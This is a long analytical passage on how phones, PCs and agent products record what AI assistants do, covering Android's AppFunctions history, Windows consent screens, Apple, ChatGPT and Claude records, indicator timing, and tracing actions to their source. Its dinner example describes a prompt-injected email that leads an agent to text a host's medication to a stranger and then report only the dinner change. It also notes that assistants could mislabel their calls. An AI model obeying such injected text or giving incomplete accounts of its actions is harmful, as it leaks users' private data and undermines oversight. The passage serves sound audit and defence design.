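She still can't tell whether the app uploaded this recording. The latest contact, recorded in universal time, was at 14:02:43 in her time zone, three seconds after the microphone turned off. It could be an upload, as the timing suggests, or equally a routine check for updates, because the file doesn't show how much data was sent or what it was. The network record doesn't include the microphone's identifier, so only the app's name and the close timing connect it to the microphone record.

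Even that clue may be lost, because the network record has times for only the first and latest of the 31 contacts. If the recorder contacts the server again on Tuesday morning and the owner exports the file that afternoon, Tuesday's time will have replaced Monday's. The file will no longer show that any contact took place just after the recording.

An app might also save the recording and send it overnight, hours after it stopped using the microphone. Or the owner might share the recording through her mail app, and the phone would then list the upload under the mail app's name, among its connections to the mail server. To link a microphone access to an upload in all these cases, the phone would have to track the recording itself from the microphone into a file, and from the file into a particular connection.

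## Android's history of which apps an AI assistant has used

To send a passport scan to an airline, an AI assistant has to take the file from one app and hand it to another. If it must go through Android to use each app, Android can list both. In May 2026, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* announced that the Privacy Dashboard would soon show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. The design follows the sensor timelines, but shows an assistant's use of other apps rather than an app's use of the microphone. It directly tests the transfer argument, and outsiders can examine part of it because Android's published source code includes a database of assistants' calls to other apps.

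### Function calls and screen automation

An assistant can use another Android app in two ways, which Android Developers' *Android 17 Beta 2* calls the AppFunctions library and the UI automation framework. With AppFunctions, a developer offers named functions, such as searching photos or creating a note, and the assistant calls them directly. These functions work much like MCP tools, except that the assistant and the app are on the same phone.

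Screen automation needs no work from the app's developer. Android opens the app on a virtual display, separate from the phone's real screen. The assistant takes screenshots of this display and sends it taps, swipes and text. The blogger utzcoz, who analysed Android's source code in early 2026, expects assistants to use AppFunctions where an app offers them and screen automation everywhere else. Function calls are faster and do not break when an app's screen is redesigned.

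During screen automation, the phone's owner can watch the assistant work through a live view that mirrors the virtual display. A function call runs in the background and shows her nothing, so she depends on the history to find out about it.

### One function call, step by step

In an example that utzcoz takes from Google, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 asks Gemini for pictures of her cat from Samsung Gallery. She never opens Gallery herself. According to utzcoz and AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a guide to the source code, such a call goes through these steps:

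1. Gallery has declared its functions in advance, and Android keeps them in a searchable index. Gemini searches the index and picks a function that finds photos.
2. Gemini sends Android a request with the name of the target app, the function's identifier and its inputs, such as "cat". It can add information about what prompted the call.
3. Android confirms that the request really comes from Gemini and that no employer's policy on a work phone forbids it.
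4. Android checks that Gemini has permission to call functions, is on the list of approved assistants and may use this particular app.
5. Android checks that the function is switched on.
6. Android connects to Gallery and passes on the request.
7. Gallery finds the photos and returns the result through Android to Gemini, if necessary with temporary permission to open the files.
8. Android writes an entry in the history.

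The list of approved assistants, or allowlist, provides much of the protection in step 4, because the permission itself is a low-risk type. The list identifies each assistant by its package name (Android's internal name for an app) and by the certificate its developer uses to sign it. An impostor that copied only the name would fail the check. An assistant that is not on the list cannot request access from the user.

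Android keeps a separate decision about whether each approved assistant may use each target app. The user can allow Gemini to use Gallery and forbid it to use a banking app, and her choice overrides decisions from other sources. But the system can also allow some access in advance. She may never have seen a prompt for it, and may first learn of it from the history.

Because of step 6, AppFunctions has a better mediation point than the microphone. App ops rely on each service to log its own accesses, but in AppFunctions one central service passes on every call and writes the history. An assistant cannot bypass the central service by calling Gallery's function service directly, because Gallery's service accepts calls only from the system. The first premise of the transfer argument therefore holds well for function calls.

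Android records a call in the history last, after checking whether it is allowed. In utzcoz's diagram, a call that fails one of the checks ends before the recording step. If an assistant tried to use a forbidden banking app ten times, the history would apparently show none of those attempts, even though they might be the best reason to remove the assistant.

The history could also miss a request that an app carried out if the assistant crashes. In the code that AOSP Books reproduces, Android skips its follow-up work if the assistant's process has died before the result arrives, and the order in utzcoz's diagram suggests that this work includes writing the history entry.

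### What an entry contains

Liao's *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, a change to Android's source code, adds the database. Each entry has a row number and eight other columns.

| Column | Contents | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| agent_package_name | The assistant that made the call | Android checks it against the caller's identity |
| target_package_name | The app that received the call | The request, which Android delivers to that app |
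| interaction_type | User query, user-scheduled task or other | The assistant |
| custom_interaction_type | A description, if the type is "other" | The assistant |
| interaction_uri | A link to the user's original request | The assistant |
| thread_id | An identifier shared by related calls | The assistant |
| access_time | The time of the call, in milliseconds | Android's library inside the assistant |
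| access_duration | How long the function ran, in milliseconds | Android |

The two app names are reliable. The time is slightly less reliable because Android's library adds it inside the assistant's process, before the request reaches the system. A malicious assistant might be able to send a false time if the system does not check it. The assistant can set the other four values to anything.

Liao's code does not save the function's identifier or inputs in the table, although Android has both when it writes the entry. They are part of the request it has just delivered.

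Suppose the woman with the cancelled flight has an assistant that works entirely through AppFunctions, and her mail and file apps offer the functions it needs. The first column below describes what the assistant did and is not in the database. The other columns show part of what the history would store.

| What the assistant did | Target app | Type | Time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched her mail for the booking | Mail | User query | 14:20:05.120 | 410 ms |
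| Opened the confirmation | Mail | User query | 14:20:07.300 | 180 ms |
| Read her passport scan | Files | User query | 14:20:09.850 | 620 ms |
| Emailed the scan to the airline | Mail | User query | 14:20:12.400 | 530 ms |

The three mail entries differ only in their times and durations. She cannot tell from the stored columns whether the assistant sent anything, and an email to a stranger would have left the same entry as the one to the airline. The exact times help a little because, unlike the rounded times in the sensor records, they show that the assistant used her files and then went back to her mail. It could have gone back to attach a file or, just as plausibly, to run another search.

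The database has no column for whether a call succeeded, either. AOSP Books describes hooks that let the system do follow-up work after both failed and successful calls. If Android logs the failures, an email that the mail app failed to send would look the same in the database as one it sent.

Leaving out the inputs makes sense because they can include the text of a message or the name of an illness. The function's name is far less sensitive, so its omission is hard to defend. Even a rough label such as "send message" would let the woman tell the last call from the first.

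### The assistant's account of why it acted

An entry's interaction type is meant to show why the assistant made the call. Liao's *Merge "Add AppFunctionAttribution APIs" into main* defines "user query" as a call that results directly from the user's request, and "user-scheduled" as one from a task the user set up earlier. For anything else, the assistant must choose "other" and write its own description.

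This has the same weakness as an app's attribution tags, because a dishonest assistant could mark every call as a user query. It could also give no reason, because that information was optional when Liao wrote the code. According to a comment in the code, the information "may become required" in a later release. Without it, four of the eight columns stay empty.

A label can mislead even when the assistant applies it honestly. Suppose that, while looking for the booking, the assistant reads a hostile email that makes it forward the passport scan. The assistant might well label the call "user query", because the call is still part of a task the woman asked for. None of the standard types covers an action prompted by something the assistant read.

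The link may be more useful because the user could open it and reread the request that started the task. Under Liao's instructions, the settings app should open the link only inside the assistant that made the call. This stops an assistant from using its history entries to send people into a different app, but it also means the assistant controls the page that is supposed to explain its behaviour.

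### How long the entries last

Android runs a cleanup every 24 hours and deletes entries more than seven days old, according to utzcoz. An entry therefore lasts between seven and eight days. Google has promised to show only the last 24 hours, as the sensor timelines did at first, so the phone may keep six more days of history than its owner can see.

The code can also delete every entry in which a particular app appears, whether as the assistant or as the target. This makes sense for an app that is no longer on the phone. But if Android runs this deletion when the user removes an app, someone who uninstalls a suspicious assistant will lose the list of apps it used just when she needs it.

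### Whether related calls stay together

The refund task produced four entries, which would be mixed with those from a restaurant booking if the user had also asked for one that afternoon. The thread identifier was meant to solve this. In the comments, Liao asks assistants to give the same identifier to all the calls in one interaction, such as the identifier of the chat in which the user made the request. The settings app could then group those calls on the screen. Grouping matters because the result of one call often explains why the assistant made a later one.

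This feature may not have survived. Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution* describes the class, or data format, that assistants use in Android 17 to give the reason for a call. The class includes the interaction type, a custom description and a link, but no thread identifier. The database in the source code that utzcoz examined still had a column for that identifier, but assistants may no longer be able to fill it through the public interface.

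Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.ExecuteAppFunctionRequest* (2026), a list of changes to the request format, includes a possible replacement. A request now has an "activity ID" as well as the information about its cause. In Android, an "activity" usually means one screen of an app, so the ID may only identify the screen that a function belongs to, rather than group calls. The list doesn't explain what the ID is for.

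The settings app could instead group entries that share a link, if the assistant attaches the same link to every call from one conversation. Like grouping by thread identifier, this depends on the assistant's cooperation.

### Whether screen automation appears in the same history

In the code that utzcoz analysed, AppFunctions and screen automation had no references to each other. A separate component tracked which apps were being automated and reported them to the launcher, the program that draws the home screen, so that the launcher could mark them. This component listed only current automation and kept no record of past sessions.

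Function calls had only an access history and screen automation had only live indicators, whereas a phone provides both for its microphone.

Google has since adopted broader names that suggest it plans to combine them. "AppFunctionAttribution" has become "AppInteractionAttribution", and Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract* refers to an "App Interaction history provider", a service that supplies the history to apps with permission to read it. But that document lists no columns and does not mention screen automation, so it is still unclear whether the history covers screen automation.

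An assistant uses screen automation mainly in apps whose developers have not offered any functions. If the history includes only function calls, those apps will be missing from it, and an owner who sees no entry for her banking app may wrongly conclude that the assistant never opened it.

In a combined history, entries for function calls would be more informative than entries for screen automation. Android could easily add the name of the function that was called. In screen automation, Android passes on a tap at a certain point on the display, and a tap on "Pay" is the same kind of event as a tap on "Back". To tell them apart, Android would have to interpret the screen or rely on the assistant's description.

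*AppInteractionContract* also mentions a list of apps to group under the name "Device assistance". If the dashboard shows that name instead of the individual apps, its entries will be less specific than the sensor timelines, which name the app.

### Indicators and settings pages

Google's May announcement described two ways for users to monitor screen automation while it runs. They can select "View progress" to watch the assistant operate the app. If they switch to something else, a notification chip that they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. The chip is the closest equivalent to the camera dot, but it is easier to notice because it lasts as long as the automation does, while a single photo lights the dot only briefly. In the same announcement, Google said that Gemini can work only in the apps the user allows and is designed to ask before it buys anything.

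The history has its own entry in the Privacy Dashboard. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2* reported that Google had renamed this entry from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". QPR stands for quarterly platform release, an update between Android's yearly versions.

In August 2026, Mehta found a separate page that still used the older word, "Agents", in the fourth test version of Android 17 QPR2. The page was under "Privacy controls" in the security and privacy settings, and its description referred to "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". The list was empty, and the page included a suggestion to install an agent.

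The page's wording fits a list of granted permissions better than it fits Mehta's reading, a dashboard for tracking what agents do. An agent that "can" act within an app may never have done so. Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager* supports the permissions reading. It describes settings screens where the user can see and manage which apps a given assistant may use, or which assistants may use a given app.

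If both features reach phones in this form, "Agents" will show what these programs are allowed to do, and "AI assistant activity" will show what they have done. This division is useful, but Google has made it harder to follow by calling the same programs both "agents" and "AI assistants". Someone who finds her assistant on the Agents page could easily mistake the page for a list of recent activity.

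Google has also announced Android Halo, a place in the status bar for agents that work in the background. Mehta compares it with the camera and microphone indicators and describes its icon as a compass rose.

### What has reached phones

Google released Android 17 on 16 June 2026. Chau (2026) said in *Check out what's new in Android 17* that Gemini Intelligence, the set of features that includes app automation, would come to "select advanced devices" later that summer. Android 17 QPR2 became stable on 10 November. *Android 17 QPR2 Released for Pixel Devices!* (Tim, 2026) lists new colour themes, blurred backgrounds and a status bar settings page among the highlights.

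The evidence for each assistant feature is uneven.

| Feature | Latest evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen automation with live view | Early preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones in February | Available on some phones |
| "View progress" and the permanent chip | Google described both in the present tense in May | Probably available wherever app automation is |
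| AI assistant activity | In a test version in May, but not yet released at the end of August, according to Mehta | Unconfirmed in the stable version |
| Agents page | Empty page in a test version in August | Unconfirmed in the stable version |
| Screens for managing assistants' access | In Android's developer documentation for version 37.2 | Documented, but unconfirmed on phones |
| Android Halo | Promised for "later this year", and not released at the end of August | Announced, with no confirmed release |

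Version 37.2 is probably the set of developer tools that came with QPR2, since Android Developers' *release notes* (2026) mention a minor release of this kind in that update. If so, the groundwork for managing assistants' access has shipped. Owners may not yet be able to open the screens, though, because Google often adds code to Android well before it switches on the feature.

The history is the feature whose release status is least clear. In May, 9to5Google described the activity monitor as introduced in Android 17, but in August Mehta wrote that the new dashboard for AI activity was not yet out. Both may be right if Google included the entry in test versions but not in the public one. When Google announced the feature, Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026) noted that the company had given neither a release date nor a picture of the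 new screen.

### The argument over Halo

Google presents Halo as a way for people to stay in touch with agents that work out of sight. *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026) reports an interview with Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google. Samat described a fixed place in the status bar where Gemini or another agent can "update you and get input from you". He argued that as agents take on longer tasks, they will sometimes have to ask a question, report progress or deliver a result.

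This is a reasonable case for a message area, but a live indicator is different. Android controls the microphone and camera dots, but Samat describes the agent as providing the updates in Halo. An agent that opened the wrong folder could truthfully report "looking for your booking" without mentioning the folder. Halo would work like those dots only if Android itself also lit the icon whenever an agent used an app. Google has not explained what triggers the icon.

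Triggs (2026), in *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, accepted that Halo may help people keep track of their agents but objected, among other things, that its icon would constantly remind people to use AI, even those who seldom do. A week later, TuttoAndroid's *Google potrebbe essere già al lavoro per risolvere una criticità* (2026) reported signs of a setting to hide the icon. The status bar page Tim describes in the stable QPR2 has switches for the battery percentage, mute and vibrate icons, but none for Halo.

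A switch to hide Halo's icon would address Triggs's complaint but make the agent's activity somewhat less transparent. Android does not let people turn off the camera dot, because an app could then use the camera unnoticed. If Halo becomes the main sign that an agent is making function calls, hiding its icon would leave those calls with no live indicator.

Triggs also doubted that other companies' agents would get the same treatment as Gemini. Google says that Halo will work with other supported agents, but Triggs found no documented way for a user to choose one and no published conditions for developers. The allowlist partly supports this doubt, because an assistant that is not on it cannot request access to any app's functions, even if the phone's owner wants it to. The list also protects people from malicious assistants, so having one is not a fault, but it is unclear which assistants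 will be allowed onto it and on what terms.

The complaint about price is out of date. In July, Gemini Spark, Google's agent for background tasks, was available only with a subscription that cost $99.99 a month. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that by November people could use Google's best Gemini agent without paying. More people will now have an agent to keep track of, including many who would never have paid for one.

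Triggs's questions about data are harder to answer. Neither Halo nor the history shows how long an agent keeps what it has read in someone's calendar or email, where it stores that information, or whether the user can have it deleted.

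## What one entry should stand for: app, folder, account or tool call

Android's assistant history puts an app's name on each line, so "Mail" appears whether the assistant opened a newsletter or sent a passport scan to a stranger. The sensor timelines avoid this problem because a microphone does only one thing, so anyone who reads that an app used it at 14:02 knows roughly what the risk was. The argument for applying the phone model to agents holds only if an agent's categories can be about as few and as familiar as "microphone", which depends on what the designer counts as one entry.

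### Why tool names make poor categories

The tool call is an obvious choice for an entry because the software around the model carries out each call and can log it exactly, but the resulting entries can be too vague to help the reader. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's tools: a browser that can click and fill in forms, a simpler text browser, a terminal, direct access to other programs' interfaces, and connectors to accounts such as Gmail. A terminal runs shell commands, which are written instructions to the computer. One command might list the files in a folder, another delete them and a third upload them to a server, but the history would record all three as "ran a shell command". "Called the mail connector" is almost as vague if the connector can search, draft and send mail.

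There are also too many tools for anyone to learn. Android's dashboard has three timelines, whereas developers have published well over 100,000 agent tools. Each developer picks the names, so a tool called "sync folder" might copy files to a server, copy them back, or delete any that are missing from the other side.

### Windows: six folders at once

Microsoft has chosen a more familiar unit, the folder. Its *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) announced in February that Windows would ask for consent "just like on your smartphone" when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone, or to install other software. Microsoft also promised to show people how apps and AI agents behave, and planned to roll that out first.

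The parts that have appeared so far mostly concern permission. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) describes separate camera, microphone and location switches for each desktop program in an August test version. Traditional desktop programs previously shared one switch per sensor, so allowing Discord to use the microphone also allowed Chrome to use it. Windows Central's *Microsoft is finally updating one of Windows 11’s oldest dialog boxes* lists the same switches in a later test version. Neither outlet reported a general release.

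Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a consent screen for agents in preview versions of Windows. The feature is off until an administrator turns it on. An agent then gets its own account on the PC and can ask for access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user chooses whether Windows should always allow this access, ask every time or never allow it.

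The choice covers all six folders together. If an agent needs a receipt from Downloads, the user also has to give it access to Documents, where she may keep her passport scan. The permission covers reading and writing, so she can't let an agent look at her files without letting it change them. Under Microsoft's principles, on the same page, privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but a single permission for six folders is none of these when the user has picked "always".

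Microsoft also states there that Windows should be able to verify agents' actions with a tamper-evident log. The page presents this as a principle and describes no access history that the PC's owner could open. In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that one part of its agent platform was ready for general use. This part, containers, confines an agent to the files and network destinations that a policy allows. Microsoft said that tools for IT teams to monitor what agents do on the PC were coming "soon". *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, from the same month, described Copilot's ability to act on a user's PC as still to come.

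In *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, Microsoft promises a better view of "what the agent did, which tools it used, and which resources it accessed". The woman with the cancelled flight wants to know this about her own agent, but Microsoft offers the view to companies' IT and security staff.

Folders would be a reasonable unit for a history, since people know what "Documents" means. But few people sort their files by sensitivity, so an entry would read "Documents" whether the agent had opened a soup recipe or a tax return.

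### Apple: requests and conversations

In Apple's record of its AI features, each entry instead stands for a request that leaves the device. When a task needs more computing power than a phone or laptop has, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI. Owners can turn on an "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" that logs these requests and any sent to outside AI services they have enabled. On a Mac, the report covers the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, and owners can export it as a structured text file.

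The report helps a user check how much of her data Apple processes off the phone, but it is little help in finding out what Siri did. It does not cover requests the phone handles entirely by itself, even if Siri sent a message as a result.

The new Siri app keeps a second record, the owner's conversations with Siri. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public test, reported that owners can keep them for 30 days, a year or forever. The app does not save some short commands, such as "set a timer". A conversation shows what the owner asked and what Siri replied, so the owner has to work out from the text which apps Siri used. This matters more now that Siri can do more, such as splitting a bill with friends from the camera, which Apple announced in June 2026.

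Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* also describes a list of excluded apps, in which Siri may not act, but it mentions no list of the apps in which Siri has acted. Apple itself keeps some data of this kind, under a random identifier that it does not tie to the owner's account. The data includes the category of each request and whether Siri completed it, for example "whether a message was sent". An owner would learn more from the category and outcome of each request, shown with the name of the app, than from a list of requests to a server.

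### ChatGPT and Claude: the session

Agent products usually group their records by task. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, chats, the agent's browsing history and screenshots of its browser stay in the conversation until the user deletes them. Users can switch between a view of the model's reasoning and actions and a view of its desktop, according to the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent*.

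A patient reader can learn more from a session history than from any phone-style history. If one of the screenshots shows the airline's refund form, the woman can see what the agent typed into it. But each session history covers only one task, whereas a phone's timeline lists every use of the microphone in one place. To find out which agents have opened her tax return this year, she has to search every conversation.

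Those conversations may be stored in different places. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, in July 2026. *ChatGPT Business Catatan Rilis*, OpenAI's release notes for business customers, explains that cloud conversations sync between devices and local ones stay on the computer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate history. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, describes the same split between cloud and local sessions in Anthropic's agent for office work.

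Companies get tidier records than individuals do. *Connected apps on ChatGPT* tells enterprise customers that OpenAI logs every app call on its compliance platform, and OpenAI's *Observability and usage* describes a dashboard where developers can inspect a session's tool calls and sub-agents. Anthropic can send tool details from Claude Cowork to a company's own monitoring system.

Even administrators don't always get one list of actions. Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for organisations that is in public beta, leaves records in four places. Anthropic says there is no log that lists every action and who asked for it. Some enterprise customers can read transcripts that show each tool call and its result, but each transcript covers only one session.

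### Account providers: the connection

An online service that issues delegated access tokens can list the programs that hold them. Google, Microsoft and other large account providers do this on a page in their account settings, which usually shows each program's name, its kind of access and a way to disconnect it. Because the page lists granted permissions, an agent that read one email would have the same entry as one that copied the whole mailbox.

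Providers also show recent activity, but for personal accounts this mostly means sign-ins and devices, which help people spot a stolen password. An agent may not appear there. For example, ChatGPT's agent lets the user take over its browser, log in to a website and hand control back. The website then issues no token to the agent, and the agent's actions appear under the user's name.

The table compares what a user can learn from each record. It includes Android's assistant history for comparison.

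| Record | One entry stands for | Tools | Files | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android's assistant history | A call to an app | The app, but not the function | None | None |
| Windows agent settings (preview) | A permission | Connectors the agent may use | Whether it may use the six folders | None |
| Apple Intelligence & PCC Report | A request sent off the device | No list of actions in apps | No list | No list |
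| Siri app | A conversation | Only what the text reveals | Only what the text reveals | Only what the text reveals |
| ChatGPT agent's conversation | A task | The agent's actions | Those visible in actions or screenshots | Sites in the browsing history |
| Claude Tag transcript (some enterprise customers) | A session | Each call and its result | Those that appear in calls | Services that appear in calls |
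| Connected-apps page | A connection | The connected program | The scope of access, if any | The provider's own account |

### How a busy agent keeps the light on

A live indicator needs a unit as well. Suppose a phone applied the camera icon's 5-second minimum to every tool call. If an agent makes *n* evenly spaced calls a minute, and each call lights the icon for *m* seconds, the icon is lit for this share of the time:

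share lit = min(1, *n* × *m* / 60)

With *m* = 5, the share reaches 1 at *n* = 12, so an agent that makes 12 or more evenly spaced calls a minute keeps the icon lit all the time. Someone who looks at it then learns only that the agent is running. With the 10-second minimum that Android uses for location, six calls a minute are enough. Calls by sub-agents also count, so three sub-agents taking turns and making four calls a minute each reach 12 together.

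Real calls come in bursts. If they arrive at random with the same average rate of *n* per minute, the icon goes dark whenever more than *m* seconds pass without a call, and the share of time it is lit becomes 1 − e^(−*nm*/60).

| Calls a minute | Lit, evenly spaced calls | Lit, random calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 12 | 100% | 63% |
| 24 | 100% | 86% |
| 36 | 100% | 95% |

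When the indicator is off, it shows only that the agent made no call for a few seconds, perhaps because the model was writing a long answer. It doesn't show what the agent used before or after, so it is no more informative than when it is on.

A light that stays on for the whole task still has some value, because a user who thought the agent had finished can see that it is still working. Google designed its notification chip for screen automation to work this way. But if a general light can only show that an agent is running, the designer may as well drop the 5-second rule and keep the light on until the task ends.

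The rule makes more sense for rare events. Suppose the agent in the refund task makes 12 calls a minute for ten minutes, and only two of the 120 calls send something to another person or company. An icon for all calls is lit for the full 600 seconds. An icon for sending is lit for 10 seconds, or 1.7% of the time, so each appearance is informative. Ten seconds is also easy to miss, so the sending icon would need a history, as the camera dot does.

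### Sorting actions by their effect

The sending icon depends on sorting calls differently, by what they do. Five effects would cover most of an agent's work: reading, changing, sending or deleting something, and spending money. People understand these words without training, and the list does not grow each time a developer publishes a tool.

An entry that shows only the effect is too vague, because "read" could mean reading a weather page or a medical letter. Entries work better when they also name the resource. Here is the refund task at four levels of detail, with invented numbers.

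| Unit | Lines | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 1 | "Get my money back for the cancelled flight" |
| App | 3 | Mail, files, browser |
| App and effect | 5 | Mail: 60 reads, 1 email sent. Files: 14 reads. Browser: 44 steps through web pages, 1 form sent |
| Tool call | 120 | Every search, click and file, in order |

Five lines are few enough to read, and they separate the sent email from the 60 calls that only looked something up. So the premise about categories can hold for agents, as long as the categories are resources and effects instead of tools.

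Several companies already distinguish reading from writing when they decide what an agent may do. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that can write need a person's approval by default. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes controls that administrators can use to let Claude read through a connector but not write. Microsoft's announcement of its containers gives the example of a coding agent that may read a live server's configuration but not modify it.

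However, splitting actions into "read" and "write" is too crude for a history. Saving a draft, emailing a stranger, paying a bill and emptying a folder all count as writing, but the user would want to know about some of them much more urgently than others.

An action labelled "read" can also send information out. When an agent opens a web page or runs a search, it sends the address or the search words to whoever runs the site. A hostile email could make an agent open a page whose address contains the user's passport number. The tool would be "open page", which sounds like reading, but a stranger would receive the passport number. A useful definition of "send" has to include any call that carries the user's information to an outsider, and software can detect such calls only by checking the inputs as well as the name of the tool.

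Someone also has to supply the labels. In Claude Cowork, an organisation can require members to approve connector tools task by task. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that a tool is exempt only if its connector labels it as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools, so Cowork treats those tools as if they could write. That default is right for an approval prompt, but in a history it would fill the page with entries marked "may have changed something". And because developers label their own connectors' tools, a dishonest developer could mark a tool that deletes data as read-only, much as an Android developer can give advertising code a harmless tag.

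Shell commands can't have a fixed label because the same terminal runs all of them, so the software has to look at what each command does to the computer. A container is well placed to do this because it has to enforce limits on files and network connections however the agent words the command. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), GitHub's command-line agent already uses such a container to constrain the code it generates. If a container also kept a record for the user, the entry could read "changed three files in Documents" instead of "ran a shell command".

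Reversibility works better as a warning that the software updates than as the basis of an entry. The warning would help readers see which entries need attention first, since a user can restore a file from the recycle bin but can't recall an email to a stranger. Whether an action is reversible often depends on the state of the account and how much time has passed. The recycle bin may empty itself after a month, and an airline may accept a cancellation only on the same day, so a permanent "reversible" label would go out of date.

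### Coarse entries or full detail

*Computer History*, a feature of software that lets agents operate a desktop computer, leaves much of the detail of an agent's actions out of its entries. Cua's *Computer History Agent Integration* describes the feature as an early preview that the user has to switch on. It stores actions encrypted on the computer and makes them available for seven days by default. An entry can contain the time, the application, the type of capability and the outcome. Cua forbids entries from containing screenshots, typed text, file paths, window titles, web addresses, or the inputs and results of tools.

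Cua's history is mainly for other agents, which may use it to pick up where an earlier task stopped. Cua instructs them to treat anything the record omits as unknown, including what the user intended. That is good advice for people too. From such a record, the woman could learn that an agent had successfully done something in her browser, but not on which site or with what text.

A thief who obtained a record of short entries would learn little from it. Short entries are also easier to read, and they stay comparable when an agent switches to a different tool for the same job.

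In the Facebook Marketplace incident, though, "sent a message" would have described every reply Muse wrote to the buyer, including the one with Matt Robb's home address.

Software also can't restore detail that was never stored, which favours storing more than the screen shows. It can reduce 120 stored calls to five lines whenever a summary is needed. However, a full record contains copies of whatever the agent read, which makes the record itself sensitive. This is less of a concern in ChatGPT's agent, where the screenshots are already in the conversation, so a summary sorted by resource and effect would expose little that the product does not already keep.

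The amount of detail in an entry could instead depend on what the agent did. For an email, the user needs the recipient and the text, which the entry can provide by linking to the copy her mail app normally keeps in the sent folder. For a payment, she needs the payee and the amount. For a deletion, the entry has to include the item's name, because she can no longer look it up.

Reading is the hardest case because it makes up most of the calls and most of it is dull. A count is enough for the 44 steps through web pages, but not for the files. A user who saw only "14 reads" would not know that the files included a passport scan as well as 13 old boarding passes, so that line has to open into a list of file names.

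## Tracing a chain of actions back to its cause

A phone's microphone timeline shows one app's name beside each entry. The argument for using this model for agents assumes that their histories can name the source of each action just as definitely. That assumption can fail even on phones, where an advertising library can read the location under a weather app's name. With an agent, tracing an action to its source means asking which software acted, for whom, on which instruction, and under the influence of which content, and these questions can have four different answers.

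### Nine calls to move a dinner

The woman with the cancelled flight also has to postpone Friday's dinner with three friends, so she asks her agent to move it to Saturday and tell the guests. The agent makes nine tool calls over the next half minute.

| Call | Time | App | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:05:02 | Calendar | Opened the dinner entry, which lists the restaurant and the guests |
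| 2 | 18:05:05 | Mail | Searched for the restaurant's name |
| 3 | 18:05:07 | Mail | Opened an email that seemed to come from the restaurant |
| 4 | 18:05:15 | Browser | A sub-agent changed the booking to Saturday at eight |
| 5 | 18:05:21 | Files | Searched for "medication" |
| 6 | 18:05:23 | Files | Opened a letter from her clinic |
| 7 | 18:05:27 | Calendar | Moved the entry to Saturday at eight |
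| 8 | 18:05:31 | Messaging | Texted the guests the new time |
| 9 | 18:05:34 | Messaging | Texted her medication to a number from the email |

The email contains a prompt injection, an instruction for any assistant that changes the booking to text the host's current medication to the kitchen. The number it gives belongs to a stranger. The clinic's letter names two drugs, and the agent texts the stranger that the host takes a blood thinner and something for epilepsy. It then correctly reports that dinner is on Saturday at eight and that the guests know.

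| Question | Voice recorder at 14:02 | Text to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Which software acted? | The recorder app | The agent, through its messaging tool |
| For whom? | The phone's owner | The phone's owner |
| On which instruction? | Her tap on "record", if she made one | The email's |
| Under the influence of which content? | Usually none | The email and the clinic's letter |

The premise still holds if "actor" means a program and the person it works for, at least once the history connects the sub-agent to the main one. But the agent's name and hers would be correct for both the text to her friends and the text to the stranger, so the names alone don't give her what she needs to tell the two texts apart.

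### The same calls as a list, a tree and a graph

A phone-style history would group the calls by app.

| App | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Calendar | 1 read, 1 change |
| Mail | 2 reads |
| Browser | 1 form sent |
| Files | 2 reads |
| Messaging | 2 messages sent |

The line for files is a useful clue because moving a dinner shouldn't require access to them. The line for messaging looks harmless because she asked the agent to send messages. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the same gap in agents' technical logs, where a tool history may show that a message was sent, but not which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data.

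A call tree also shows which steps launched which others. The software gives each step an identifier and stores with it the identifier of its parent, the step that launched it.

```
Request: move Friday's dinner and tell the guests
└─ Main agent
   ├─ 1 Calendar: open the dinner entry
   ├─ 2 Mail: search
   ├─ 3 Mail: open an email
   ├─ Sub-agent
   │  └─ 4 Browser: change the booking
   ├─ 5 Files: search
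   ├─ 6 Files: open the clinic's letter
   ├─ 7 Calendar: move the entry
   ├─ 8 Messaging: text the guests
   └─ 9 Messaging: text another number
```

She can now see that all nine calls came from one request, and that the sub-agent was working for her agent. Without the parent links, the booking change might look like the work of an unrelated program. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain with a similar missing link. One agent delegates a task to another, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task.

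The tree still doesn't connect the clinic's letter to the text, because a parent link shows only what launched a step, not what information the step used. The main agent launched eight of the nine calls directly, so most of the tree is a list of calls with times.

A data-flow graph records the information instead. Here are its arrows, written out as a table.

| Source | Used in calls | What it contributed |
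|---|---|---|
| Her request | 1, 4, 7, 8 | The task and the new day |
| 1, the dinner entry | 2, 4, 7, 8 | The restaurant, the entry to move and the guests |
| 2, the mail search | 3 | Which email to open |
| 3, the email | 5, 6, 9 | The instruction and the stranger's number |
| 4, the booking page | 7, 8 | The time of the new booking |
| 5, the file search | 6 | Which file to open |
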